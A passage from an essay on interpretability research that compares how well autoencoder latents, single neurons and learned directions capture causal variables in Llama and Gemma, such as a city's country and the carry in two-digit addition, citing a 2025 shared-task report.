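Latents did worse than single entries on every variable here, although autoencoders are meant to find better units than single entries. The scores for cities are also less impressive than they look, because an edit that does nothing would score about 50, since the swap shouldn't change the answer in half of those tests. The latents for a city's country averaged exactly 50, with 57 in the best layer.

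Only the learned directions could be fitted to the algorithm's answers, which gave them an advantage. But the single entries were as fixed as the latents and were selected in the same way, so supervision can't explain why the latents did worse than the single entries. A poor result for a latent may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the algorithm. The autoencoders in the Llama 3 70B study might do better on the games Demircan and colleagues trained them on, but the benchmark includes no task where a model learns from rewards.

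*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from an open competition on the same benchmark. One team entered this part, with two extensions of distributed alignment search that add non-linear steps during training. For Llama, both raised the average for a city's country from 58 to 70, for its continent from 75 to 83 or 84, and for its language from 63 to 72. Nobody entered a new method based on latents. The more flexible extension did no better than the simpler one on cities. Arad and colleagues cite the work on unrestricted maps as a reason to check that the variables exist in the model.

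That check matters most for the carried 1. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a 1 to the tens. Replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 2B, every method performed at chance. In Llama, even the learned directions showed only faint signs of success, and the one new entry averaged 53, no better than the learned directions.

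Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: the models may add without carrying, or they may represent the carry non-linearly. They hope more complex methods will find a non-linear carry. But a flexible enough map could produce the right answers in either case. A high score from such a map would be convincing only if it held up on new numbers and the same kind of map failed to fit algorithms that add without carrying.
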